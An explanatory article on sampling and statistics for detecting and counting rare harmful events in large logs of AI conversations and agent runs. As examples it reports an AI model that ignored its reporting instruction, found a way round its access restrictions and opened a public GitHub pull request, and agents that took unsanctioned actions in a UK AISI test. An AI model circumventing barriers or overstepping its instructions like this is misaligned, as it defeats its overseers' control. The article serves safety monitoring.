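# Detecting Rare Harmful Events in Large Logs of AI Outputs

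## What makes rare harms in AI logs hard to find and count

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of what those systems write and do. A large service's log holds millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A small share, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million, contains a harmful event, such as a reply that leaves a user in danger or a program accessing something its operator had told it not to. People search logs to find individual cases, so that someone can help the user, stop the program or fix the fault. They also want to know how often these events happen, because a company can't tell whether its product is getting safer just from the number of cases it has found. A search that is good at finding cases usually gives a wrong estimate of how often they happen, and this conflict causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

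Rarity alone makes harms hard to find and count. The simplest way to count harmful conversations is to read a random sample, but if one conversation in a million is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. Testing before release has the same problem. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that an event too improbable to show up in tests will still occur regularly once the public uses the model. ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, according to a figure cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), so something that happens to one user in a million each week happens to over 800 people.

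### What a log holds and what counts as harm

A log is any record an AI system produces as it runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) includes in this the model's inputs (user messages, instructions), its outputs, responses from its environment (web pages, error messages) and metadata such as timestamps. Besides visible replies, the outputs can include reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and tool calls (its requests to run a program, search the web or edit a file). A chatbot's log is mostly messages, while the log of an agent, a system that pursues a goal in a loop and chooses its own steps, may contain thousands of tool calls from a single task.

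None of this material is labeled "harmful", so someone has to define what counts as harmful. Two examples show how much there is to decide.

The first example is a chatbot's failure to give a suicidal user crisis resources. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in the logs of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. They counted a failure when clinicians confirmed that a session contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury and the system had supplied no crisis resources, such as the 988 hotline number. Because the failure is an omission, there is no phrase to search for. The searcher has to find users at risk, who often express themselves indirectly, and then check what the chatbot gave them. One Ash user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and later messages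 that used only the code did not trigger the product's safety classifier.

The other example is an agent that acts without authorisation. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, describes a test in which OpenAI told a model to report its results only in Slack, the workplace chat program. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that blocked outside access, then opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) on the public site GitHub. Coding agents open pull requests all the time. This one was a violation because the model had ignored an earlier instruction and worked around a barrier, but a reader who saw only the final tool call would see nothing wrong. The benchmark's public rules also asked for a pull request, so anyone defining unauthorised action has to decide whose instructions count.

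### The unit of counting

A rate is the number of events divided by the number of units. The analyst chooses what counts as one unit, such as a message, a conversation, an agent run, or a user. Changing the unit can change the rate several-fold even when the events stay the same.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how the rate of a rare harm depends on whether one counts users or messages. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages did. One such message is enough to put a user into the 0.07%, but all the ordinary messages that user sent that week still count in the denominator of the message rate. The user rate is better for estimating how many people may need help, and the message rate is better for estimating how much material a message filter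 would catch. OpenAI's suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

With agents, an overall rate can hide large differences between models even within a single test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs (8.2%). Seven models took part, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and 17 of the actions came from one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs. If the institute had split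 the runs evenly, about 17 to a model, Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned actions in roughly half of its runs, and no model would have had a rate of 8.2%. The institute had also switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safety filters, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

Small units can hide an event altogether. OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be spread across messages, and a message that names only a colour looks harmless unless the analyst also reads the user's earlier explanation of the code. Larger units require records that an analyst may not have. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, but privacy restrictions limited them to single chats, so they could not study anything that builds up over weeks. The choice of unit also affects the number of Ash failures, which was three when counted by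 session. One of those users got a hotline recommendation two sessions later, and another had received crisis resources seven days before and received them again three days after, so counting by user over a longer period might leave only one failure.

Some analysts weight the units. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, measure posts by users rather than AI outputs, and they count views:

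$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of views of post $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. Setting every $C_j$ to 1 gives the share of posts that break the policy. If one post in a thousand breaks the policy but gets half of all views, the rate is 0.1% by post and 50% by view.

### Finding and counting in a log of a million

In a hypothetical log of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 are harmful. With each conversation as a unit, the prevalence, meaning the true share of units that contain the harmful event, is 0.1%. The operator runs a detector, which is any automatic system that scores or flags units as possibly harmful. This detector flags 90% of the harmful conversations and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

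| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (found) | 9,990 (false alarms) | 10,890 |
| Unflagged | 100 (missed) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of harmful units that the detector flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless units that it flags (9,990 of 999,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged units that are harmful (900 of 10,890, or 8.3%).

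Precision is lower than the other two measures because it depends on how common harmful conversations are in the log, as well as on the detector. In a log of a million conversations with only one harmful one, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most one real case. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

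This is still a good detector for a safety team. Reviewers who read all the flagged conversations will find 900 harmful ones, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size.

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't reliably estimate how common the harm is. In this example, the true prevalence is 0.1%. The detector flagged 1.09% of the log, about eleven times the true prevalence, and 8.3% of the flagged conversations were harmful, which is 83 times the true prevalence. Dividing the 900 confirmed cases by the million conversations in the log gives 0.09%, which is close only because the detector's recall is 90%. The reviewers can't know that without reading conversations the detector didn't flag, and with a recall of 30% they would have reported 0.03% with equal confidence. Changes to the detector also distort comparisons over time. If the company raises the detector's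 threshold to reduce the reviewers' workload, and recall drops from 90% to 45%, confirmed cases fall from 900 to 450 and the product appears twice as safe even though the rate of harm hasn't changed.

The Ash logs are a real example of the shifting denominator. A judge, a language model prompted with a written definition to decide whether a unit is harmful, had flagged 800 of 20,000 sessions for review. The three failures are 0.38% of the flagged sessions and 0.015% of all sessions. Stamatis and colleagues rightly give both figures and label the larger one as conditional on flagging. A reader who takes 0.38% as the rate for all sessions will overestimate it by a factor of 25.

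How much checking a search needs therefore depends on its purpose. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and easy to confirm by hand, and safety monitoring may need only a few confirmed incidents, so the search should miss as few as possible and tolerate false alarms. They warn that when a claim is about what causes a behaviour, ignoring either false positives or false negatives can bias the estimate. The table shows that claims about frequency need the same care.

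Some methods serve both purposes with one search. Dobi and colleagues oversample posts that look risky, then use inverse-probability weighting, which counts each sampled post as one divided by its chance of being drawn. Any such method has to give unflagged units some chance of review. Dubois and colleagues likewise advise sampling the unflagged cases when checking a detector that reports only its hits. In the example, only one unflagged conversation in about 9,900 is harmful, so a reviewer could spend weeks on them without finding one, which helps explain why people check only the flagged cases. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents, researchers hand-checked a sample of the agent logs that an automated tool had flagged. This is a sound test of precision, but it leaves recall unknown.

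### Where bias gets in

Logs are already a selected sample before anyone runs a detector. Analysts often remove incomplete runs when they prepare a log, which is sensible for checking a benchmark. But if an operator stopped a run because the agent was misbehaving, removing that run also removes the record of the misbehavior. Parts of a record can also be missing. Without the instruction to report only in Slack, for example, the GitHub episode looks like routine work.

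People then review only some of the logs, such as those flagged by a detector or by user complaints. Dobi and colleagues note that relying on user reports has weaknesses, because people under-report many harms and some do not report content they were seeking. For example, a user who asks a chatbot for dangerous content and receives it has little reason to report it.

Someone then has to label what the search found, and the labels depend on who is labelling and what they are asked. When clinicians judged for OpenAI whether responses in mental-health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. In the Ash audit, where clinicians mainly had to decide whether a session contained any suicidal or self-harm content, agreement was 97%. When only a few units in a thousand are harmful, even a modest rate of disagreement over the harmless ones can produce more disputed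 labels than there are harmful units.

Finally, people choose which labelled units train a detector and which test it. Suppose the operator in the example tests the detector only on labelled conversations, and reviewers have labelled only flagged ones. Statisticians call this partial verification. The test includes the 900 harmful conversations that were flagged but none of the 100 that were missed, so measured recall is 100%.

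### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statistical theory can prove that an estimate is right on average if its assumptions hold, for instance that every unit had a known chance of entering the sample. The proof does not establish that they hold in a given log. In a simulation, the researcher plants the harmful units and so knows the true rate and can measure exactly how far off a method is, but only on made-up data. In controlled experiments on detectors, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the mix of training examples, and measure the effect, though the test data may contain far more harm than a real log does.

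Evidence from systems in daily use is more realistic but harder to check. Pinterest has run its measurements every day for over a year, but it keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential. Audits of real conversations are only as accurate as the labels supplied by judges and clinicians, some of whom work for the company being audited.

Incident reports can show that a kind of event happens, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed. They appeared during limited internal use of a model, and OpenAI suspended access to it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that raw incident counts mix up how readily people report, how much people use the systems and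 how often a given use does harm. They propose defining every count as the number of events of a specified kind, per period, among specified subjects exposed in a specified way.

One worked example shows how hard rare harms are to count. It estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The number of bad responses therefore rose while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. But those rates rely on OpenAI's results for "challenging" test conversations, which OpenAI picked because they were likely to go wrong, and OpenAI says that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The counts of bad responses are therefore probably far too high. The downward trend in the rate may still hold, because a bias that stays constant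 largely cancels out when one year is compared with the next.

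## How to sample a log for likely harm and still estimate its true rate

Simple random sampling gives every conversation in the log the same chance of selection, so it needs no detector and no guess about where the harm is. However, reviewers have to read a lot of conversations.

In the example log of a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing no harmful ones. An analyst needs to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

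Estimating the rate takes far more. If $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of conversations read, the standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that distance to 20% of $p$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \frac{1-p}{p} \approx \frac{96}{p}$$

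For a rate of 0.1%, this is about 96,000 conversations. At two minutes each, they would take one reviewer 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) makes the same calculation for social media posts. It finds that getting within 10% instead of 20% would take about 384,000 labels, because halving the error requires four times as large a sample.

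A random sample of 96,000 conversations contains about 96 harmful ones, and the precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on that smaller number. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of harmful cases found. To get the same precision from less reading, an analyst has to find more harmful cases per thousand conversations read, while still being able to estimate how common they are in the whole log.

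### What a sample with no harmful cases shows

Suppose an analyst reads $n$ conversations and finds nothing harmful. The natural estimate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

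The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. The result is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. They credit the formula to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30.

If none of 1,000 sampled conversations is harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3%, or at most 3,000 harmful conversations in the log. The true number is 1,000, so the bound is correct, but as an estimate it is three times the true number.

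Analysts sometimes use the bound as an estimate anyway because it seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can give misleading results when the number is used in later calculations. Suppose a team looks for 20 kinds of harm in the same 1,000 conversations and finds none. Adding the 20 bounds of 0.3% gives 6%, although the same sample limits the combined rate of all 20 harms to 0.3%. Comparing products by their bounds is also misleading, because a product with 1,000 clean conversations would look ten times as dangerous as one with 10,000.

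The paper recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution for the rate based on what the analyst already knows, and updating it with the sample. If earlier evidence is equivalent to one harmful case in 2,000 conversations, another 1,000 clean ones lower the expected rate to one in 3,000. The prior is hard to choose when there is little earlier evidence. After 1,000 clean conversations, two standard "noninformative" priors give different expected rates, about 0.1% for the uniform but about 0.05% for the Jeffreys.

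### Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately

A detector can tell reviewers where harmful conversations are likely to be. To use it without biasing the estimate, the analyst divides the log into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size. If stratum $h$ holds $N_h$ of the log's $N$ conversations and the sample from it has a harmful share of $\hat p_h$, the estimate for the log is

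$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Neyman (1934) made the case for this design in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. According to The Survey Statistician (2023), statisticians generally treat the paper as the start of modern sampling theory. The popular alternative at the time was to build a sample that looked like a small version of the population.

However bad the detector is, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the analyst repeated the sampling many times. A random sample from each stratum gives an unbiased estimate of that stratum's rate, and the analyst knows each stratum's exact size. If the detector flagged conversations at random, the two strata would have the same rate and the weighted average would still be correct. Wei and colleagues note that a poor classifier can make the estimate less efficient but cannot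 bias it, because people supply the final labels. This assumes that those labels are right.

### Reading 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations

In the example, the detector flags 10,890 conversations, 900 of them harmful, and leaves 989,110 unflagged, 100 of them harmful. Reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each group.

They will find about 83 harmful conversations among the flagged ones in the sample. Scaling that up to the whole flagged group gives a fairly precise estimate of roughly 900, with a 95% margin of about 180 either way.

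The unflagged sample is much less useful because about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none. The table shows the possible results, assuming 900 flagged conversations are harmful.

| Harmful cases in the unflagged sample | Chance | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 989 | 48% |
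| 2 | 0.5% | 1,978 | 31% |

The true values are 100 missed cases and 90% recall, and no row comes close to them. The estimated number of missed cases is still right on average, since a 9% chance of 989 plus a small chance of more works out at 100. But reviewers take only one sample. They will report a perfect detector if it contains no missed cases, and a detector that misses about half the harm if it contains one.

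Estimated recall is also wrong on average, because it is a ratio of two estimates. Its average over the possible samples is about 95%, while true recall is 90%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) reports the same upward bias in searches for relevant documents in lawsuits. In one example, true recall was 25% and the estimates averaged 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to take a small sample, because it is less likely to turn up something they missed.

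The rule of three gives a more honest reading of the clean sample. The unflagged rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, and 0.3% of 989,110 is 2,967 missed conversations. Recall could therefore be as low as

$$\frac{900}{900 + 2{,}967} \approx 23\%$$

The detector actually catches 90% of harmful conversations, but after reading 2,000 conversations from the log, the reviewers can't rule out that it catches fewer than a quarter of the harmful ones. As far as they can tell, the rate of harm in the log could be anywhere from about 0.09% to 0.39%.

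Reading more unflagged conversations helps only slowly. To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers have to rule out more than 225 missed cases, which means reading about 13,200 unflagged conversations and finding no harmful ones. If the unflagged group contains 100 harmful conversations, a sample that large has only a 26% chance of containing none of them. If the reviewers find one, they need to read still more.

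The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails here. It assumes that estimates follow a symmetric bell curve around the truth, and when a sample of unflagged outputs contains no harmful ones, it gives their rate of harm a standard error of zero. When Webber simulated large legal searches, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true recall 86% of the time. On data from a 2009 evaluation, the formula gave one search an upper limit of 107% recall. He recommends a Bayesian method that gives both groups a weak prior, equivalent to half a relevant and half an irrelevant document, and then simulates the possible values of recall. In the same simulations, that method's intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. In the example, it would give an interval from about 27% to nearly 100%. The lower end is slightly above the 23% from the rule of three because the prior gives extra weight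 to very low rates.

### How to divide a labelling budget

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations because there are so many of them. Each one in the sample stands for 989 conversations in the log, while each flagged one stands for about 11. In the example, the estimated number of harmful conversations has a standard error of about 90 from the flagged group and 314 from the unflagged group. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 327. Reading every flagged conversation would remove that group's error but lower the total only to 314.

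Neyman allocation gives the division of labels that makes the total error smallest. For a budget of $n$ labels, stratum $h$ receives

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_h$ measures how much the labels vary within the stratum. A group in which nearly everything is harmless has a small $\sigma_h$ and needs few labels for its size. But the unflagged group is about 90 times as large as the flagged group, so the formula still assigns it about 1,540 of the 2,000 labels, leaving about 460 for flagged conversations. This lowers the standard error from 327 to about 288, which is a worthwhile but modest gain.

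Webber reached a similar division using a different method. He compared intervals for recall across searches of varying quality and found that putting 20% of the labels in the retrieved group and 80% in the rest was close to the best choice for all of them. He also noted that this division makes the estimate of precision less accurate. A safety team that reads flagged conversations to find cases will want nearly the opposite division, so a team that wants both to find cases and to estimate recall may need two labeling budgets.

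The formula needs each group's harm rate, which is what the reviewers are trying to find out, so Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample from each group. When harm is rare, a pilot of 100 unflagged conversations may include no harmful ones. The estimated $\sigma_h$ is then zero, and the formula assigns no further labels to the unflagged group, where they are most needed. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to each pilot. In the example, this overcorrects, assigning about 97% of the labels to the unflagged group, but for estimating a rate that is a much safer mistake than assigning none.

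One study tested the approach on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. A keyword filter had an accuracy of nearly 95% but caught only a third of the toxic comments. To estimate how many the filter missed, the study used a language model to sort the unflagged comments into strata by risk. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst needed no fewer. Using more strata helped only up to a point, because each one needed its own pilot. The reduction was limited partly because about 4% of the unflagged comments were toxic, which is common enough that random sampling needs only around 2,200 labels.

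### Drawing conversations in proportion to a risk score

Dividing a log into flagged and unflagged conversations discards information. Most detectors give each conversation a score, and a conversation just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one with a score near zero. Analysts can instead make each conversation's chance of selection depend on its score, then apply inverse-probability weighting.

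Suppose a log contains four conversations, one of them harmful, and an analyst draws one to estimate the number of harmful conversations. A good detector might give the harmful conversation a 70% chance of selection and the others 10% each. If the analyst draws the harmful one, the estimate is 1/0.7, or about 1.43 cases. Otherwise it is zero. Over repeated draws, the estimate averages 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 1, the correct number. A bad detector might give the harmful conversation a 10% chance and the others 30% each. Drawing the harmful one then gives an estimate of 1/0.1, or 10 cases. The average is again 1, but the individual estimates vary more. If the harmful conversation has no chance of selection, however, the estimate is always zero, and more sampling cannot correct it.

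The general version is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. The analyst makes $n$ draws, returning each conversation to the log before the next draw. Conversation $j$ has chance $p_j$ on each draw, and $y_j$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of harmful conversations in the log is

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Each draw has an expected value of $\sum_j p_j \times (y_j/p_j)$, where the sum covers the whole log. The chances cancel, which leaves $\sum_j y_j$, the true number of harmful conversations. This works even if the score is inaccurate, outdated or biased against some topic, as long as the analyst knows the chances actually used in the draw. The only exception is a harmful conversation with $p_j = 0$, which drops out of the sum. An analyst who samples only conversations scoring above 0.01 therefore estimates only the number of harmful conversations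 above that score. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem at Pinterest by adding a small constant to every score and filling in missing scores, so that even content the detector has never scored can be sampled.

The variance shows what a bad score costs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{harmful}}\frac{1}{p_j} - T^2\right)$$

A single harmful conversation with a tiny chance of selection can greatly increase the standard error. Sampling in exact proportion to an accurate probability of harm can therefore find far more harmful conversations than simple random sampling, yet estimate their number no better. In the example, accurate scores would be about 8.3% for every flagged conversation and 0.01% for every unflagged one. Sampling in proportion to these scores would put 90% of the draws in the flagged group. The 100 harmful conversations in the unflagged group would then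 have so little chance of selection that 2,000 draws would give a standard error of 707, the same as simple random sampling with 2,000 draws.

Favouring risky conversations less strongly reduces the standard error. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for choosing the chances of selection that minimise the variance at a fixed cost. If every label costs the same, the best chances here are proportional to the square root of the probability of harm. They put about 24% of the draws in the flagged group, almost the same as Neyman allocation, and lower the standard error to about 290. Random sampling would need nearly 12,000 conversations to match that. Scores from a real detector are rarely accurate probabilities, so the best adjustment varies, and an analyst has to find it by trial.

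A study of Swedish police reports shows both the benefit of using classifier scores to choose a sample and the danger when a sample of unflagged reports contains no hate crimes. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) trained a classifier to recognise hate crimes, which make up about 0.4% of reports. They first tested the method on reports whose labels they already knew, repeating the sampling 10,000 times. With 500 draws weighted by score, the standard error was 102 cases, compared with 600 for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would have needed about 12,900 reports to match that precision.

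They then applied it to the 1.46 million reports from 2022. One of the researchers labelled 200 score-weighted draws, giving an estimate of 6,051 hate crimes with a standard error of 548. They calculate that a random sample would need about 28,000 reports for the same precision. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of score-weighted sampling, because they computed the standard error from the 200 draws, and hate crimes with very low scores would rarely appear in so few. In the earlier simulation, such cases occasionally entered the sample and pushed the estimate far too high. The simulation's figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which cases one sample happened to include.

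The same researchers also tried two strata, reading 100 reports that the classifier had predicted to be hate crimes and 100 that it had not. They found 60 hate crimes in the first group and none in the second, which gave an estimate of 4,618 with a standard error of 263. That standard error is about half that of the score-weighted estimate, but it was calculated as if the second group were certain to contain no hate crimes. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 43,000 for that group. When Waldetoft and colleagues used the classifier's scores to adjust the second group's total, the estimate rose to 6,193 and the standard error to 1,220. The increase of about 1,600 came entirely from the scores, since they had found no hate crimes in that group.

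Most sampling systems don't return a conversation to the log after drawing it, since reading it twice would waste a label. For this case Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, provided another estimator:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i\ \text{in sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that conversation $i$ appears anywhere in the sample, not its chance on a single draw. In a simple random sample $\pi_i$ is $n/N$, so each harmful case counts as $N/n$ cases, as in the ordinary estimate. The two estimators differ little when each conversation has a small chance of selection. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), also from Pinterest, uses the Hansen-Hurwitz formula as an approximation in that case and recommends a Horvitz-Thompson version when the sample takes a larger share of the log. In the example, reviewers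 read 9% of the flagged conversations, and drawing without replacement lowers the standard error for that group from 95 to 90.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If one conversation stands for 100,000 others and the rest stand for ten each, that one label decides the result. Kish's effective sample size is a common warning sign for this problem. With $a_i$ as the weight of each sampled conversation, it is

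$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

When all the weights are equal, the formula gives the actual sample size. For 1,000 flagged conversations with a weight of about 11 each and 1,000 unflagged ones with a weight of 989 each, it gives 1,022, so the flagged half of the sample adds almost nothing to the total.

The effective sample size of 1,022 describes precision well for quantities unrelated to the detector's score, such as the average length of a conversation. For the rate of harm, however, the same 2,000 labels are about as precise as 9,300 random ones, because most of the harm is in the lightly weighted half. An analyst who judged the design by its effective sample size alone would reject a good design. The formula also uses only the weights, so it gives 1,022 whether the unflagged sample contains ten harmful conversations or none. An analyst should therefore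 also report the number of harmful cases found in each stratum.

### Several conversations from one user or agent run

The calculations so far treat each draw as independent evidence, but harmful events often come in groups. A user in crisis may have many risky conversations in a week, and an agent that has got around one restriction may take several unauthorised actions in the same run. Once reviewers have read one conversation from a user in crisis, they learn less from that user's next one than from a new user's.

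This matters when reviewers choose users or runs first and then read several units from each, which is often convenient because the context is already in front of them. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. For groups of equal size $m$ it is approximately

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels of two units from the same group. Suppose reviewers read ten conversations from each of 100 users and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so their 1,000 conversations are worth about 270 independent ones. If none is harmful, the upper bound is about 1.1% instead of 0.3%. At a correlation of 1, where each user's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless, the reviewers have in effect sampled 100 users and the bound is 3%.

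Reviewers can avoid most of this loss by reading fewer conversations from more users. They must also adjust the weights, because a conversation's chance of selection is now the user's chance multiplied by the conversation's chance within that user's history. If they draw one user in 100 and read five of that user's 50 conversations, each conversation has a chance of one in 1,000 and a weight of 1,000. They should calculate the standard error from the differences between users, since the users are the independent draws. Dobi and colleagues suggest such a two-stage design for estimating how many people saw harmful content, rather than how many views it received.

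Drawing conversations individually from the whole log removes the problem when estimating that log's rate, but grouping still matters for predicting next month's rate. If the 1,000 harmful conversations came from 1,000 different users, the total would typically change by about 3% from month to month by chance alone. If they came from 20 users with 50 conversations each, it would typically change by about 22%, because it would depend on how many such users the service had that month. Even a company that knew this month's rate exactly, having read every conversation in the log, could mistake the departure of a few users for an improvement in its product.

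## How to measure a detector or a judge when harm is rare

The estimates so far depend on human readers, who can label only a small part of a log. A detector or a judge can label every unit but will mislabel some, and when harm is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Some of the units that a detector flags are harmful, and the rest are false alarms. If $\theta$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of the log that it flags is

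$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

In the example log of a million conversations, the first term is 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09% and the second is 1% × 99.9% = 0.999%. They add up to 1.089%. The equation also holds for a judge if its "harmful" verdicts are treated as flags.

### Why precision depends on prevalence

Precision is the first term's share of the total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\theta}{r\theta + f(1-\theta)}$$

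Precision in the log is 0.09/1.089, or 8.3%. If the developer had tested the same detector on 1,000 conversations, half of them harmful, it would have flagged 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 5 of the 500 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both cases, so precision differs only because the share of harmful conversations does.

Dividing the first term by the second gives the odds that a flagged unit is harmful:

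$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of harm by 90. That raises the odds from 1:1 to 90:1 on the balanced test set, but only from 1:999 to about 1:11 in the log. A detector with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags in the log to be right.

The same formula can use published results to estimate a classifier's precision on a log with a different prevalence. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, trained five classifiers to recognise harmful replies from seven open-weight language models. In their test set, 3.56% of replies were harmful. The best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, had a recall of 87.6% and a precision of 74.9%, which imply a false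 positive rate of about 1.1%. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be about 7.5%. The actual precision could be higher, because about half of the study's prompts were malicious and the harmless conversations in an ordinary log are probably easier to recognise.

### Comparing the usual measures

The table compares the detector from the example with a narrower one, which catches half of the harmful conversations but raises a tenth as many false alarms. The last column is for a detector that flags nothing. Reviewers read flagged conversations in random order, then randomly chosen unflagged ones.

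| | Example detector | Narrow detector | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 33% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ROC area | 0.945 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Harmful cases found in 2,000 readings | 165 | 500 | 2 |
| Harmful cases found in 11,000 readings | 900 | 505 | 11 |

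Accuracy, the share of all units that a detector classifies correctly, is the least useful measure when harm is rare. A detector that flags nothing misses every harmful unit but is still 99.9% accurate, because 99.9% of the log is harmless.

F1 combines precision and recall as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. It ignores the harmless units that the detector correctly leaves alone, so a detector can't score well by flagging nothing. But it depends on prevalence because precision does. The fine-tuned Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.81 on the test set, but its F1 would be about 0.14 in a log with a prevalence of 0.1%. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed case and a false alarm are rarely equally bad for a safety team.

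Most detectors give each unit a score, and the operator flags units that score above a chosen threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful unit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on prevalence, so an ROC curve from a balanced test set also applies to the log, provided that the harmful and harmless test units resemble those in the log.

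A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an area under the curve equal to the prevalence, which is 0.001 in the example. The narrow detector's area of 0.17 is about 170 times the area from guessing. Areas from test sets with different shares of harmful units are not comparable.

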